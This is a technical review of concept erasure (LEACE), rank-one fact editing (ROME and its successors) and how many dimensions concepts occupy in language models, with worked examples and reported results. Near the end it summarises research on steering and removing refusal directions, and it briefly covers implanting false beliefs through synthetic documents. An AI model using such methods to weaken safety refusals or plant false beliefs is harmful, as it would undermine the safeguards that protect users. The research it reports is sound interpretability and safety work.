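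In a two-dimensional example from Belrose and colleagues, the first coordinate X₁ and the label Z are independent, and each equals −1 or 1 with equal probability. The second coordinate is X₁ + Z. The class averages are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so δ = (0, 2). An orthogonal projection therefore has to delete the whole second coordinate. The covariance matrix has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), which gives k = (−0.5, 0.5), so LEACE maps (x₁, x₂) to (x₁, x₁).

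| State | Label | After orthogonal projection | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 0) | −1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (−1, 0) | 1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| (−1, −2) | −1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

Both edits erase the label completely, but the orthogonal projection moves states by an average squared distance of 2, compared with 1 for LEACE. The first coordinate contains no information about the label but helps predict the second, so LEACE uses the first coordinate to restore part of what the orthogonal projection removes. In whitened coordinates, the state (1, 2) is (0.45, 1.34). Removing its component along the whitened δ leaves (0.89, 0.45), which converts back to (1, 1).

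A rank-one LEACE edit to hidden states from BERT, an older language model, reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender to chance. The edit lowered the accuracy of predicting a person's profession only from 79.3% to 77.3%. INLP did not reduce gender accuracy to chance even after removing 100 dimensions.

Oblique projections can lengthen a state, as in the example above, which sends (1, 0) to (1, 1). When Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE at every layer, some models' states grew until the computation failed. They fixed this by averaging the LEACE matrix with an orthogonal projection that also satisfies PΣ_XZ = 0. Any weighted average of two such matrices satisfies it too, so the averaged matrix still erases the concept.

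### When ordinary removal is already optimal

If Σ is the identity, then k = δ/‖δ‖² and LEACE reduces to removing one direction, (I − vvᵀ)h, where v is the unit vector along δ. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves that when the hidden states are whitened and have average zero, removing the direction of a steering vector computed as the difference between two class averages is the smallest affine edit that linearly erases the concept.

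The assumption is stronger than necessary, since δ only needs to be an eigenvector of Σ. But real hidden states can be very far from whitened. *Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment by Token-Level Optimal Transport in a Language-Agnostic Space* (2026) reports that a single axis accounts for 89.6% of the variance at layer 13 of Gemma 3 4B. Removing δ from such states still equalises the class averages and so erases the concept, but it may move the states much further than LEACE would.

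Ordinary removal sets the coordinate along v to zero, while LEACE first centres the states by subtracting their average, so the average state doesn't change. Without centring, every state shifts by the same extra amount. A retrained linear classifier can correct for this shift by adjusting its bias, but the shift may affect the model's later layers.

### Removing one feature while keeping another

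LEACE minimises the total change to the data, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular feature is preserved. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) work out what one would have to give up to get such a guarantee.

Suppose that feature A has direction u and feature B has direction v, with cosine ρ between them. Orthogonal removal of v shortens A's direction to √(1 − ρ²) of its length. An oblique map can do better and satisfy both Pu = u and Pv = 0. To see the price, write u = ρv + √(1 − ρ²)s, where s is a unit vector orthogonal to v. Applying P to both sides gives

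Ps = u / √(1 − ρ²)

So the map has to stretch s by a factor of 1/√(1 − ρ²). The factor is 1.25 at a cosine of 0.6, 2.3 at 0.9 and 7.1 at 0.99. At a cosine of 1 or −1, no linear map can keep one feature and remove the other. Allowing small errors helps only a little. At a cosine of 0.99, if P can stretch vectors by at most a factor of two, the error in keeping A plus what remains of B must total at least about 0.72, when each direction has length 1.

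They also tried fitted erasers on 30 small networks that compress 16 features into four dimensions, with A and B pointing in opposite directions. They used AUROC, which is 0.5 at chance and 1 for perfect ranking, to measure how well B's output detected B. LEACE lowered the AUROC from 0.853 to 0.502 but raised the error in reconstructing A from 0.020 to 0.044. Direction removal gave similar results. Because the networks are tiny and the researchers imposed the geometry, the experiment illustrates the constraint but doesn't show how often it affects language models.

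Erasing a concept with many dimensions can do more damage. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) treats an entire second set of vectors describing the same inputs as the concept to erase. Σ_XZ can then be invertible, and if it is, PΣ_XZ = 0 forces P to be zero. Exact LEACE then deletes the whole representation, including features only weakly related to the concept.

### Language subspaces: capture, removal and accuracy

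*Beyond Accuracy* (Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these operators on language models. Earlier work had suggested that suppressing language-specific directions in the middle layers improves mathematical reasoning in languages other than English. The paper tested separately whether language-specific subspaces capture the difference between languages, whether projecting them out removes the language, and whether doing so improves answers.

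They used four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and eleven languages. They fitted subspaces on translations of 7,500 competition problems (the MATH dataset) and tested them on 250 grade-school problems (MGSM). One kind of subspace came from the differences between the languages' average states, which limits it to ten dimensions. The other came from the main directions in which a problem's states vary across its translations.

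The researchers took the difference between a problem's states in two languages and measured capture as the share of its squared length inside the subspace. Capture was lowest in the middle layers. At the layer where each model's capture was lowest, ten dimensions captured 24.0–44.8% of the difference on MGSM with the first kind of subspace and 29.6–46.2% with the second. Ten main directions of the hidden states, found without language labels, captured more than the average-based subspace in two of the four models, so the capture is real but not very specific to language.

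The removal results depended on whether the probes were retrained after the edit. Fully projecting out the average-based subspace lowered the accuracy of probes trained on the unedited states to 24.3–35.7% in three models, though one model's probe stayed at 94.6%. Probes retrained on the edited states stayed above 99.7% in every setting. Someone who tested only the original probes would probably have concluded that most of the language information was gone.

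The retrained probes' results do not contradict the theorem, because an eraser's guarantee covers only the texts it was fitted on. Removing the full average-based subspace makes all eleven language averages equal on the MATH problems, which is the condition for linear erasure there. The probes ran on MGSM, where the averages can differ, and this mismatch probably explains much of the result.

Punglia and colleagues then edited Qwen2.5-7B during generation in 37 configurations that differed in the subspace, its rank, the strength of the edit and the operator. The operators were orthogonal projection, a LEACE-style oblique projection, and a filter that shrinks each direction according to its estimated language signal. An answer counted as jointly correct if it was right and in the problem's language.

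| Edit | Accuracy | In the right language | Jointly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.80% | 99.82% | 62.62% |
| Most accurate: orthogonal, rank 10 | 65.75% | 80.58% | 53.82% |
| Best joint score: orthogonal, rank 1 | 64.47% | 99.31% | 64.22% |

Twelve of the 37 configurations raised accuracy, but only three raised the joint score. The best joint gain was 1.60 points, but that configuration was both chosen and scored on MGSM, so the gain needs to be tested on new problems.

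The accuracy gains may come from the model switching languages. Without editing the hidden states, Punglia and colleagues replaced the prompt's worked examples and answer cue with English ones. In Qwen2.5, this raised accuracy by 1.78 points on nine languages and lowered the share of answers in the right language by 64.71 points.

The generation experiments also don't test erasure, because the reference setting subtracted only 0.3 of the language component in the middle layers and added 0.3 in the upper ones. A linear classifier can undo a partial subtraction by increasing its weights along the same directions, so the component remains linearly readable.

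### What a linear guarantee leaves open

The theorem assumes the eraser uses the true class averages, but in practice it uses estimates. In *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, Razdan and Balamurugan (2026) used separate data to fit each eraser, train a new probe and test that probe. Across three models and seven traits, such as sycophancy and humour, the probes' balanced accuracy (the average over classes, with chance at 0.5) was 0.893 before editing. It fell to 0.663 after rank-one LEACE and 0.669 after 20 dimensions of INLP. It stayed at 0.893 after removal of a random direction and after a soft filter that shrinks directions without deleting any.

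LEACE removed much of the linear signal, but not all of it. Errors in the estimated averages are a likely reason, because each eraser was fitted on only 120 states, each with more than a thousand dimensions. With exact averages and unlimited data, linear probes trained with a convex loss should have done no better than a constant prediction.

The guarantee also covers only the labels used to fit the eraser. *Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment* fitted LEACE on one set of languages, and accuracy at identifying those languages dropped sharply. Accuracy stayed at almost 100% for six other languages, including German, Turkish and Swahili.

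A bigger gap is that nonlinear classifiers may still recover the concept. If one class has states −1 and 1 in equal numbers and the other has only 0, the averages are equal, but squaring the state separates the classes perfectly. Real data have similar structure. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) trained small neural networks to predict gender from BERT's hidden states for online biographies. Accuracy was 99.4% before LEACE and 98.6% after it. A model's later layers are also nonlinear, so they could use the same information, but a probe can't show whether they do.

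One test is to erase the concept and see how the model's predictions change. The result depends on the erasure method. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from one BERT layer at a time. LEACE removed 17 dimensions and had its largest effect at layer 11, while INLP removed 360 and had its largest effect at layer 6. INLP's result is hard to trust because deleting 360 dimensions also damages other information.

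Erasing a concept throughout a model takes more care, because each edit changes the states that later layers receive. Erasers fitted separately on the unedited model may therefore fail when used together. Belrose and colleagues fit them in order, running the edited states through each layer before fitting the next eraser. In LLaMA-7B, erasing part of speech this way raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. An orthogonal method that also satisfies PΣ_XZ = 0 raised it to 3.24, and removing random subspaces of the same rank left it at 0.69. The model seems to rely on part of speech, but general damage could account for some of the increase, because the random control matches only the number of dimensions removed, not how far the states move.

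*Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026) points out that an eraser can also fail if the network producing the states keeps training while the projection stays fixed, because training can move the private information into directions that the projection doesn't remove. The paper proposes refitting the eraser every five epochs.

Saillenfest and Lemberger try to close the nonlinear gap by matching the classes' whole distributions instead of only their averages. Their method, LEOPARD, learns an orthogonal projection UUᵀ that keeps r dimensions. It minimises the maximum mean discrepancy between the projected classes:

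MMD² = E[κ(x, x′)] + E[κ(y, y′)] − 2E[κ(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are independent states from one class, y and y′ are independent states from the other, and κ is a similarity score that decreases with distance. With a Gaussian κ, the discrepancy is zero only if the two distributions are identical, in which case no classifier, linear or nonlinear, can separate them. A second term in the loss keeps the columns of U close to orthogonal unit vectors. The method works better after an orthogonal version of LEACE has removed the linear signal.

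On the biographies, this combination lowered the neural networks' accuracy at predicting gender to 59.7%, where a constant guess scores 53.5%. But it kept only 250 of the 768 dimensions, and accuracy at predicting professions fell from 80.0% to 70.1%. With 150 dimensions, gender accuracy was 55.9% and profession accuracy was 65.5%. Some of the loss in profession accuracy may be unavoidable, because gender and profession are correlated in the data. Saillenfest and Lemberger also trained their probes for at most 20 iterations, so a stronger probe might recover more gender information.

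## Rank-one changes to weights that rewrite a fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), the best-known method for rewriting a fact. ROME changes one weight matrix in one layer so that a model completes "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Paris" instead of "Seattle". It applies the same least-squares idea as LEACE, which makes the smallest change to hidden states that removes a concept.

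### The MLP as a store of keys and values

Meng and colleagues call the vector of an MLP's neuron activations a key, k, and call the output matrix W's product with it, Wk, a value, v. They suppose that W fits many key-value pairs at once, so that the key for "Space Needle" produces a value that encodes the Space Needle's properties. Any matrix maps inputs to outputs, so the substantive part of the hypothesis is that keys represent subjects and values represent facts about them.

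"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" chose where to edit with causal tracing, which finds the hidden states that matter for a fact. The model first runs normally, then runs again with random noise added to the subject's token vectors. A third run keeps the noise but makes an interchange, replacing one hidden state with its value from the normal run. If the right answer becomes likely again, that state carried information about it.

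On 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the state at layer 15 on the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. For the MLP and attention measurements, they restored ten adjacent layers together, because restoring a single layer's MLP output did almost nothing. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers look up facts at the subject's last token, and conjectured that any one of those layers could store any fact.

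### Deriving the update

Let the columns of K be the stored keys, let C = KKᵀ, and let Δ be the change to W. The edited matrix has to send a chosen key k* to a chosen value v*, so Δ must satisfy

Δk* = r, where r = v* − Wk*

Among all such changes, ROME picks the one that least disturbs the outputs for the stored keys, which means minimising ‖ΔK‖². (Meng and colleagues minimise the total error on the stored pairs, but they assume that W already fits those pairs as well as possible, and then the two problems have the same solution.)

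Each row of Δ is a separate problem. Row δᵢ has to satisfy δᵢ·k* = rᵢ while minimising δᵢᵀCδᵢ. Using a Lagrange multiplier λᵢ for the constraint gives Cδᵢ = λᵢk*, so δᵢ = λᵢC⁻¹k*. The constraint then fixes λᵢ = rᵢ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*). Stacking the rows gives

Δ = (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The edit takes the dot product of the input with the reading vector C⁻¹k* and adds a proportional multiple of r to the output. LEACE's reading vector has the same form, with the covariance matrix Σ in place of C and the class difference δ in place of k*.

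Every row is a multiple of C⁻¹k*, so Δ has rank one. The rank is one only because the researcher asks for one new output at one key. It would still be one if the network stored the old fact across a hundred directions, in another layer or not at all. Asking for new outputs at two keys would give a change of rank at most two. The rank of a ROME edit therefore reflects how many constraints the researcher set and is no evidence about how the network stores facts.

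As an example, let W be the identity and let the stored keys be (2, 0) and (0, 1), so C is diagonal with entries 4 and 1. Let k* = (1, 1) and v* = (1, 6), which makes r = (0, 5). Then C⁻¹k* = (0.25, 1), its dot product with k* is 1.25, and Δ has rows (0, 0) and (1, 4). The edited matrix has rows (1, 0) and (1, 5) and sends (1, 1) to (1, 6), as required.

The edit also changes the outputs for the two stored keys, from (2, 0) to (2, 2) for the key (2, 0) and from (0, 1) to (0, 5) for the key (0, 1). The total squared change is 4 + 16 = 20. If the edit had read the input along k* instead, the total would have been 31.25. Some damage is unavoidable because the two stored keys already span the plane.

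### Choosing the key and the value

A real model's stored keys are unknown, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from neuron values on Wikipedia text. To compute k*, they put each of 50 short random texts before the subject and average the neuron values at the subject's last token.

The method finds v* by gradient descent. It replaces the MLP's output at that token with a free vector z and adjusts z until the model gives "Paris" a high probability. A second term in the loss penalises changes to what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a tower. The procedure does not require v* to resemble the vector the model would have produced had it learned the new fact in training.

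The relation, here "is located in", affects only v*. Since the state at a token doesn't depend on later tokens, the edited layer adds the same vector at "Needle" whatever follows it in the sentence.

### The original tests

Meng and colleagues tested the method on CounterFact, their dataset of false statements. They measured efficacy as the share of edits after which the new answer is more probable than the old one. The paraphrase score is the same measure on reworded prompts. Specificity is measured on prompts about similar subjects, for which the old answer is still correct. It is the share of these prompts on which the old answer remains more probable than the new one.

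| Model and edit | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| GPT-J, ordinary fine-tuning of one layer | 100.0% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

These were strong results in 2022, when competing methods either failed on paraphrases or also changed the answers for similar subjects. But the scores compare only two answers, so an edit can pass even if the model would write neither. Meng and colleagues also said that ROME edits one fact at a time and in one direction only. For example, changing the location the model gives for the Space Needle does not change the landmark it names for Seattle.

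They then ran ROME at different layers and tokens. On average across facts, edits generalised best at the subject's last token and around layer 18, close to where tracing had found the largest effects. They took the match as evidence that they understood both where and how the model stores facts.

### Edits succeed where tracing finds little

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared causal tracing results with editing success for individual facts. They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J already completed correctly, ran causal tracing on each one, and applied ROME to it separately at nine layers. They measured success as the rise in the new answer's probability divided by the largest possible rise.

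The tracing effect at a layer barely predicted whether editing that layer would succeed. If editing works by overwriting a stored fact, it should work best at the layers where tracing locates that fact. But at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. Across all the edits, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6% of the variance in success. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7%, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

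The 94.7% is less dramatic than it sounds, because ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last. Much of the variance probably comes from failures at the last layer, and there was little other variation for tracing to predict. The conclusion does not depend on this one measure, since it also held for paraphrases and similar subjects, for GPT-2 XL and for a second dataset.

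Hase and colleagues also tried to make editing resemble tracing more closely. They erased facts, strengthened them, and trained the model to give the right answer despite noise on the subject. For these edits they used ROME, two forms of fine-tuning, and MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads each edit over several layers. Tracing explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variance, with the largest gains when the edit used a noisy subject, as tracing also does.

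Their explanation is that each layer adds to the residual stream, so an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. Makelov and colleagues propose instead that such edits can work through a normally dormant pathway. In either case, a successful edit at layer 6 is poor evidence that layer 6 stored the fact, because an edit at layer 17 would probably have succeeded too. Tracing may still help choose the token, since ROME works best on average at the subject's last token.

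*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) skips tracing. It writes a new association between two tokens into a single spare MLP neuron. The edit works at every depth measured, including the first layer. In one case, the target token moved from 578th place to first among the model's predictions wherever the trigger token occurred, and the model's loss on other text increased by a quarter of one percent.

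### Letting the model write its own answer

Many papers score edits under teacher forcing, where the test supplies the correct earlier tokens of the target answer as the model predicts each later one, and ignores any output beyond the target's length. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared this with free generation in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, using questions that the models had previously got wrong and another language model as the judge. Across six editing methods and three models, average success was 95.6% under teacher forcing and 38.9% under free generation. For R-ROME, a variant that fixes an inconsistency in how ROME's code computed keys, success fell from 98.7% to 69.1% on Llama-3-8B.

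A smaller experiment on 3,000 questions changed one part of the test at a time. R-ROME scored 98.5% under teacher forcing, 96.7% when the model generated its own tokens, and 95.4% when a judge replaced token matching. Its score fell to 47.8% when the model also had to stop generating on its own. Edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it or added something false, which is a real problem for users but not a failure to store the answer. Adding task instructions to the prompt raised the score to 55.6%, so the test format accounts for part of the drop.

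### Many edits in a row

In practice, corrections arrive one after another. Yang and colleagues found that after 1,000 successive R-ROME edits, the success rate under free generation was 0.1% on all three models, and accuracy on unrelated questions was at most 2.8%.

The formula suggests that one reason is that ROME computes C only once, from ordinary text, so later edits are not constrained to preserve earlier ones. In the two-dimensional example, a second edit with the key (0, 1) would add its full correction to the output for (1, 1).

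In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) propose a further cause. Hidden states vary much more along some directions than others. At layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, the largest and smallest singular values of the states differ by a factor of about 100 million. The same size of shift can therefore be negligible relative to normal variation along one direction and enormous along another. They found that this relative distortion correlated at −0.86 with ROME's success rate over a sequence of edits. However, this may be only because distortion and damage both grow with the number of edits. For AlphaEdit, a later method designed to leave stored keys' outputs unchanged, the correlation was weak and not statistically significant.

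After sequential edits with AlphaEdit, Llama-3.1-8B gave the new answer 69.5% of the time under free generation, while the rate with ROME had fallen to almost zero. But the model edited with AlphaEdit scored only 8.6% on questions that required using the new fact, for example by reversing the relation or reasoning from it.

### Negations and consequences

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, edited models to say that the mother language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux is English. The edited models also completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". All nine methods they tested, which come from the same line of work as ROME, failed this way on all four datasets.

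This is unsurprising given how the edit works. The word "not" comes after "Darrieux", so the edited layer writes the same vector with or without it, and only later computation can differ between the two sentences. Unedited language models can also mishandle negation, so a fair test compares the edited fact with facts the model learned in training.

A related weakness is that edited models often fail two-step questions, which require combining the edited fact with another. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, used ROME at layer 5 of GPT-J to change one of the two facts each question needed. When the edited fact came first, the model answered rephrased questions about it correctly 92.5% of the time but the two-step question only 28.3% of the time. When the edited fact came second, the figures were 79.7% and 3.9%.

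In the second case, the question never names the edited subject. An edit about the Burj Khalifa can affect the answer to "Which country is the tallest building in the world located in?" only if the model identifies the building and then produces a key similar to the edit's. If that happens after layer 5, the edit comes too early to help. Putting copies of the edit in six layers raised accuracy on these questions to 39.8% but lowered specificity on CounterFact from 76.3% to 17.0%. These figures probably overstate the problem for newer models, because the prompts discouraged the model from writing out intermediate steps and GPT-J may get many two-step questions wrong even without an edit.

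Ren and colleagues edited a newer model, a version of Llama-8B trained to reason before answering. A single ROME edit produced the new answer only 36% of the time, and the model's written reasoning often returned to the old fact.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested more distant consequences in Llama 3.3 70B. After implanting the claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked the model for smart-oven code, bakery safety rules and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. The model generally failed to apply facts implanted with AlphaEdit to such tasks. Fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents written as if the claim were true often succeeded, except with blatantly false claims. The comparison puts AlphaEdit at somewhat of a disadvantage, because the researchers had to break each detailed story into single-sentence edits.

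### Where rank-one editing stands

Researchers still use rank-one editors. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) uses R-ROME as its main editor to study which layer to edit, and still measures success under teacher forcing. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026) reports 99.6% efficacy and 94.0% generalisation for a newer method after 2,000 successive edits to GPT-2 XL, so collapse after many edits is not inevitable. Efficacy covers the edited statement and generalisation covers its paraphrases, but neither score covers the statement's consequences.

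Retrieval currently looks better than weight editing for keeping a model's facts up to date. Ren and colleagues tested a simple method that looks up the new facts and puts them in the prompt, and it beat every weight edit they tried. After sequential edits on the reasoning model, retrieval gave the new answer 90% of the time and correctly answered 45% of the questions that required using that answer, compared with 46% and 8% for AlphaEdit. Unlike a weight edit, though, retrieval makes each query slower.

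## Whether a concept takes one direction or several

Researchers have to measure separately how many dimensions the network uses for a concept, because the rank of a ROME edit does not show this. The answer depends on what they count.

### Four meanings of dimension

The dimension of a concept can mean the number of directions that vary with it, the number needed to decode it, the number sufficient to produce a behaviour, or the number one must remove to stop that behaviour.

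These numbers can differ even in a tiny model. Suppose a model answers in French if either of the first two coordinates of its hidden state exceeds 0.25, and in English otherwise. English prompts always give the state (0, 0, 0), while French prompts give (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) or (1, 1, 1).

| Meaning | Number | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Directions that vary with the concept | 3 | The French states differ from the English one in three independent directions |
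| Directions needed to decode it | 1 | The first two coordinates add up to at least 1 for French and 0 for English |
| Directions that suffice to produce the behaviour | 1 | Adding (1, 0, 0) to the English state makes the model answer in French |
| Directions one must remove to stop it | 2 | Removing the first two coordinates always gives English, and no single removal does |

Removing one direction cannot stop the model from producing French in every case, because either of the first two coordinates can trigger it alone. Removing a unit vector v from the state (1, 0, 0) leaves a first coordinate of 1 − v₁², and removing it from (0, 1, 0) leaves a second coordinate of 1 − v₂². Since v₁² + v₂² is at most 1, at least one of these is 0.5 or more, which is above the threshold. The third coordinate varies with the language, but no later computation uses it.

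The number of directions needed also depends on how much of the concept one wants to control, such as one weekday or all seven. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for concepts with many values, therefore includes a diversity score that measures whether steering covers the whole concept.

### The rank sweep

A rank sweep estimates how many directions are enough, or how many must be removed. The researcher orders the candidate directions, edits along the first, then the first two, and so on, and measures each edit's effect on held-out prompts. If the effect rises up to t directions and then levels off, the estimate is t.

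*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* turns this into a definition. Let S(k) be the share of responses that are coherent and show the intended change when the edit uses k directions. A behaviour has steering dimension t if

S(k + 1) ≥ S(k) for k < t, and S(k) ≈ S(t) for k ≥ t

Both conditions have to hold for adding the directions and for removing them. Adding and removing can give different results. In the French example, adding works fully with one direction, but removing the first coordinate stops French for only one of the three French states. Removing the second as well stops it for all three.

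The estimate also depends on the order of the directions. If the sweep had started with the unused third coordinate, removing one direction would have stopped French for none of the states, removing two for one state, and removing three for all three. The curve would then have levelled off at three directions instead of two, so the estimate is only an upper bound. This matters in practice because principal component analysis (PCA), a common source of directions, orders them by how much the data vary along them, not by their effect on behaviour.

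A curve can also flatten or fall for reasons unrelated to the concept. In one of the refusal study's two models, removing three or five directions made responses less coherent, which lowered the score. Adding directions means tuning more strengths, so a plateau may partly reflect poor tuning. Editing any large enough subspace will have some effect, so a sweep needs random subspaces of the same size for comparison.

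Sometimes accuracy does not clearly level off as the subspace grows. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a subspace so that interchanges along it produce a chosen output. They tried up to 8 dimensions for weekdays and months and up to 16 for hours and ordinary addition, and the largest subspace usually did best. Accuracy may still have been rising at 8 and 16 dimensions, or it may have nearly levelled off earlier, so these numbers are not estimates of the concepts' dimensions.

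### Days and months on a circle

The best-known multi-dimensional case comes from Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. To distinguish a multi-dimensional feature from a set of one-dimensional features, they call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts that are statistically independent or are never active together. For example, latitude and longitude might be independent parts, and dog breeds, each with its own axis, would never be active together.

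Points on a circle cannot be split in the first way. If the horizontal coordinate is 0.6, the vertical one must be 0.8 or −0.8, so the two are not independent, and rotating the circle does not make them so. Real data rarely fit such definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure degrees of reducibility. One measure is the smallest mutual information between the parts across all rotations. The other is the largest share of points that any one projection puts close to zero.

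They searched for such features with sparse autoencoders, which approximate each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. For GPT-2, they grouped similar dictionary directions into 1,000 clusters and ranked the clusters by irreducibility. The clusters for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, and each formed a circle in calendar order. They found few other interpretable examples and could not tell whether more exist.

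This shows how the states vary, but not whether the model uses the circle. GPT-2 has the circles but answered only 8 of 49 questions like "Two days from Monday is" correctly. Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29, so Engels and colleagues ran their interventions on those two models.

They trained a linear probe on the five main directions of variation at the weekday's token, mapping each state to the point (cos 2πa/7, sin 2πa/7), where a is the day's number. Then they replaced the state with the average state over all prompts, moved within the probe's plane to a different day's point. This also removed everything else specific to the original prompt from that token.

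In early layers, this two-dimensional edit changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole state with one from a prompt about the other day. So two dimensions are enough to convey the day to the rest of the model. The edit also usually had a larger effect than interchanging all five main directions, but that comparison is less informative because the interchange left the rest of the original state in place, which could still have carried the old day.

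In layer 5 of Mistral, they also moved the state to a grid of points inside and outside the circle. The model's answer followed the point's angle, which no single coordinate can specify. A plane taken from the sparse autoencoder at layer 8, instead of from the labelled probe, worked almost as well there, with an average logit difference of −2.01 compared with −2.58 for the probe's plane (lower is better). When they applied both layer-8 planes two layers earlier, the autoencoder's plane still reached −2.32, while the probe's had almost no effect.

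#### Adding without turning the circle

Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B calculates with days and months by adding numbers rather than by rotating a point around a circle. To find the month six months after August, for example, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. The addition happens around layer 18 at the last token of the prompt. Probes could not reliably find a circle for the answer at that token until layers 22–25.

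The strongest evidence comes from swapping states between months questions and ordinary sums. Feucht and colleagues took the part of the state from "6+8=" that lay in their trained subspaces and put it into a months question. The model then answered February, and across such tests it did about as well as on unedited months questions. When they put states from months questions into sums, the model answered with the expected number, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and it never answered with a month.

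States for 3 and 15 also led to different numbers, which a circle of months could not explain because it puts both at March. The model seems to use circles for the sum, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 instead of 7 or 12. Feucht and colleagues had to push states along these circles at ten times their normal size to change the answers, which suggests that other features matter too.

The two studies are compatible because Engels and colleagues edited the weekday's own token in early layers, while Feucht and colleagues studied the last token in later ones. The model can use a plane to pass the day to later layers without doing the addition in that plane. But Feucht and colleagues' findings do weaken Engels and colleagues' description of the circles as the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks, at least for Llama-3.1-8B.

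#### Seven points or a continuous ring

Engels and colleagues also found that "very early on Monday" moved Mistral's state towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday. They took this as a sign that the circle represents continuous time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested that idea, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B.

They found the same shifts, but clock times moved the state by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. About 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the weekday plane. When they moved the state halfway to the next day, the model's predicted hour for an event changed by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move along a "late minus early" direction outside the plane changed the predicted hour by one to two hours.

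When the prompt left the day uncertain, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the state also stayed near one day's angle rather than falling between the two. It moved towards the centre as the two days became equally likely. At an even split, it was 21–27% closer to the centre than when the prompt left no doubt about the day. The angle in the plane therefore seems to encode the day, and the radius seems to encode confidence.

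Gupta and colleagues then moved the state around the ring in equal steps at layer 2. The output changed little near each day and quickly between days. The same movement at layer 28 gave a smoother response, which helps explain why earlier work that steered near the output had found a smooth ring. They are cautious about the uneven response at layer 2, because part of the effect comes from the scores of the weekday words themselves. Weekdays are also discrete, so colours or temperatures might behave differently.

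Seven separate points on a circle still span a plane, so the weekday feature remains two-dimensional. The follow-up instead undermines the practice of drawing a curve through a few average states and treating every point on it as meaningful.

### Refusal and concept cones

Studies of refusal report different numbers of dimensions, partly because they count different things. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found concept cones of up to five dimensions. A concept cone contains all combinations of some basis directions with non-negative weights, and each combination should control the behaviour by itself. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed directions for 11 categories, such as safety refusals and requests with missing information. The cosine similarity between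 these directions was typically 0.4–0.6, yet steering along any of them gave nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The choice of direction mostly affected the style of the refusal. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* found that one dimension was enough to capture refusals that come from safety training, but five were not enough to capture refusals in general contexts.

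A behaviour with a five-dimensional cone may need only one direction. In the French example, adding any unit vector with non-negative weights on the first two coordinates makes the model answer in French, so one direction is enough even though the cone has two dimensions.

The basis directions of a cone are orthogonal but not necessarily independent mechanisms. Wollschläger and colleagues found that editing one direction in earlier layers changed how strongly later states pointed along another, orthogonal one. This can happen even with a linear layer. If v and r are orthogonal and a later layer adds r(v·h), removing v early also removes what that layer would have added along r. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore propose a stricter test, in which removing either direction must leave the state's cosine with the other unchanged at every layer.

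### Poor search or several dimensions

A failure to steer along one direction does not prove that the concept has several dimensions. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* argues that a useful direction often exists but takes a lot of searching to find, because the best layer and strength differ between concepts. Many evaluations use the same layer for every concept, so they could miss a vector that works a few layers away.

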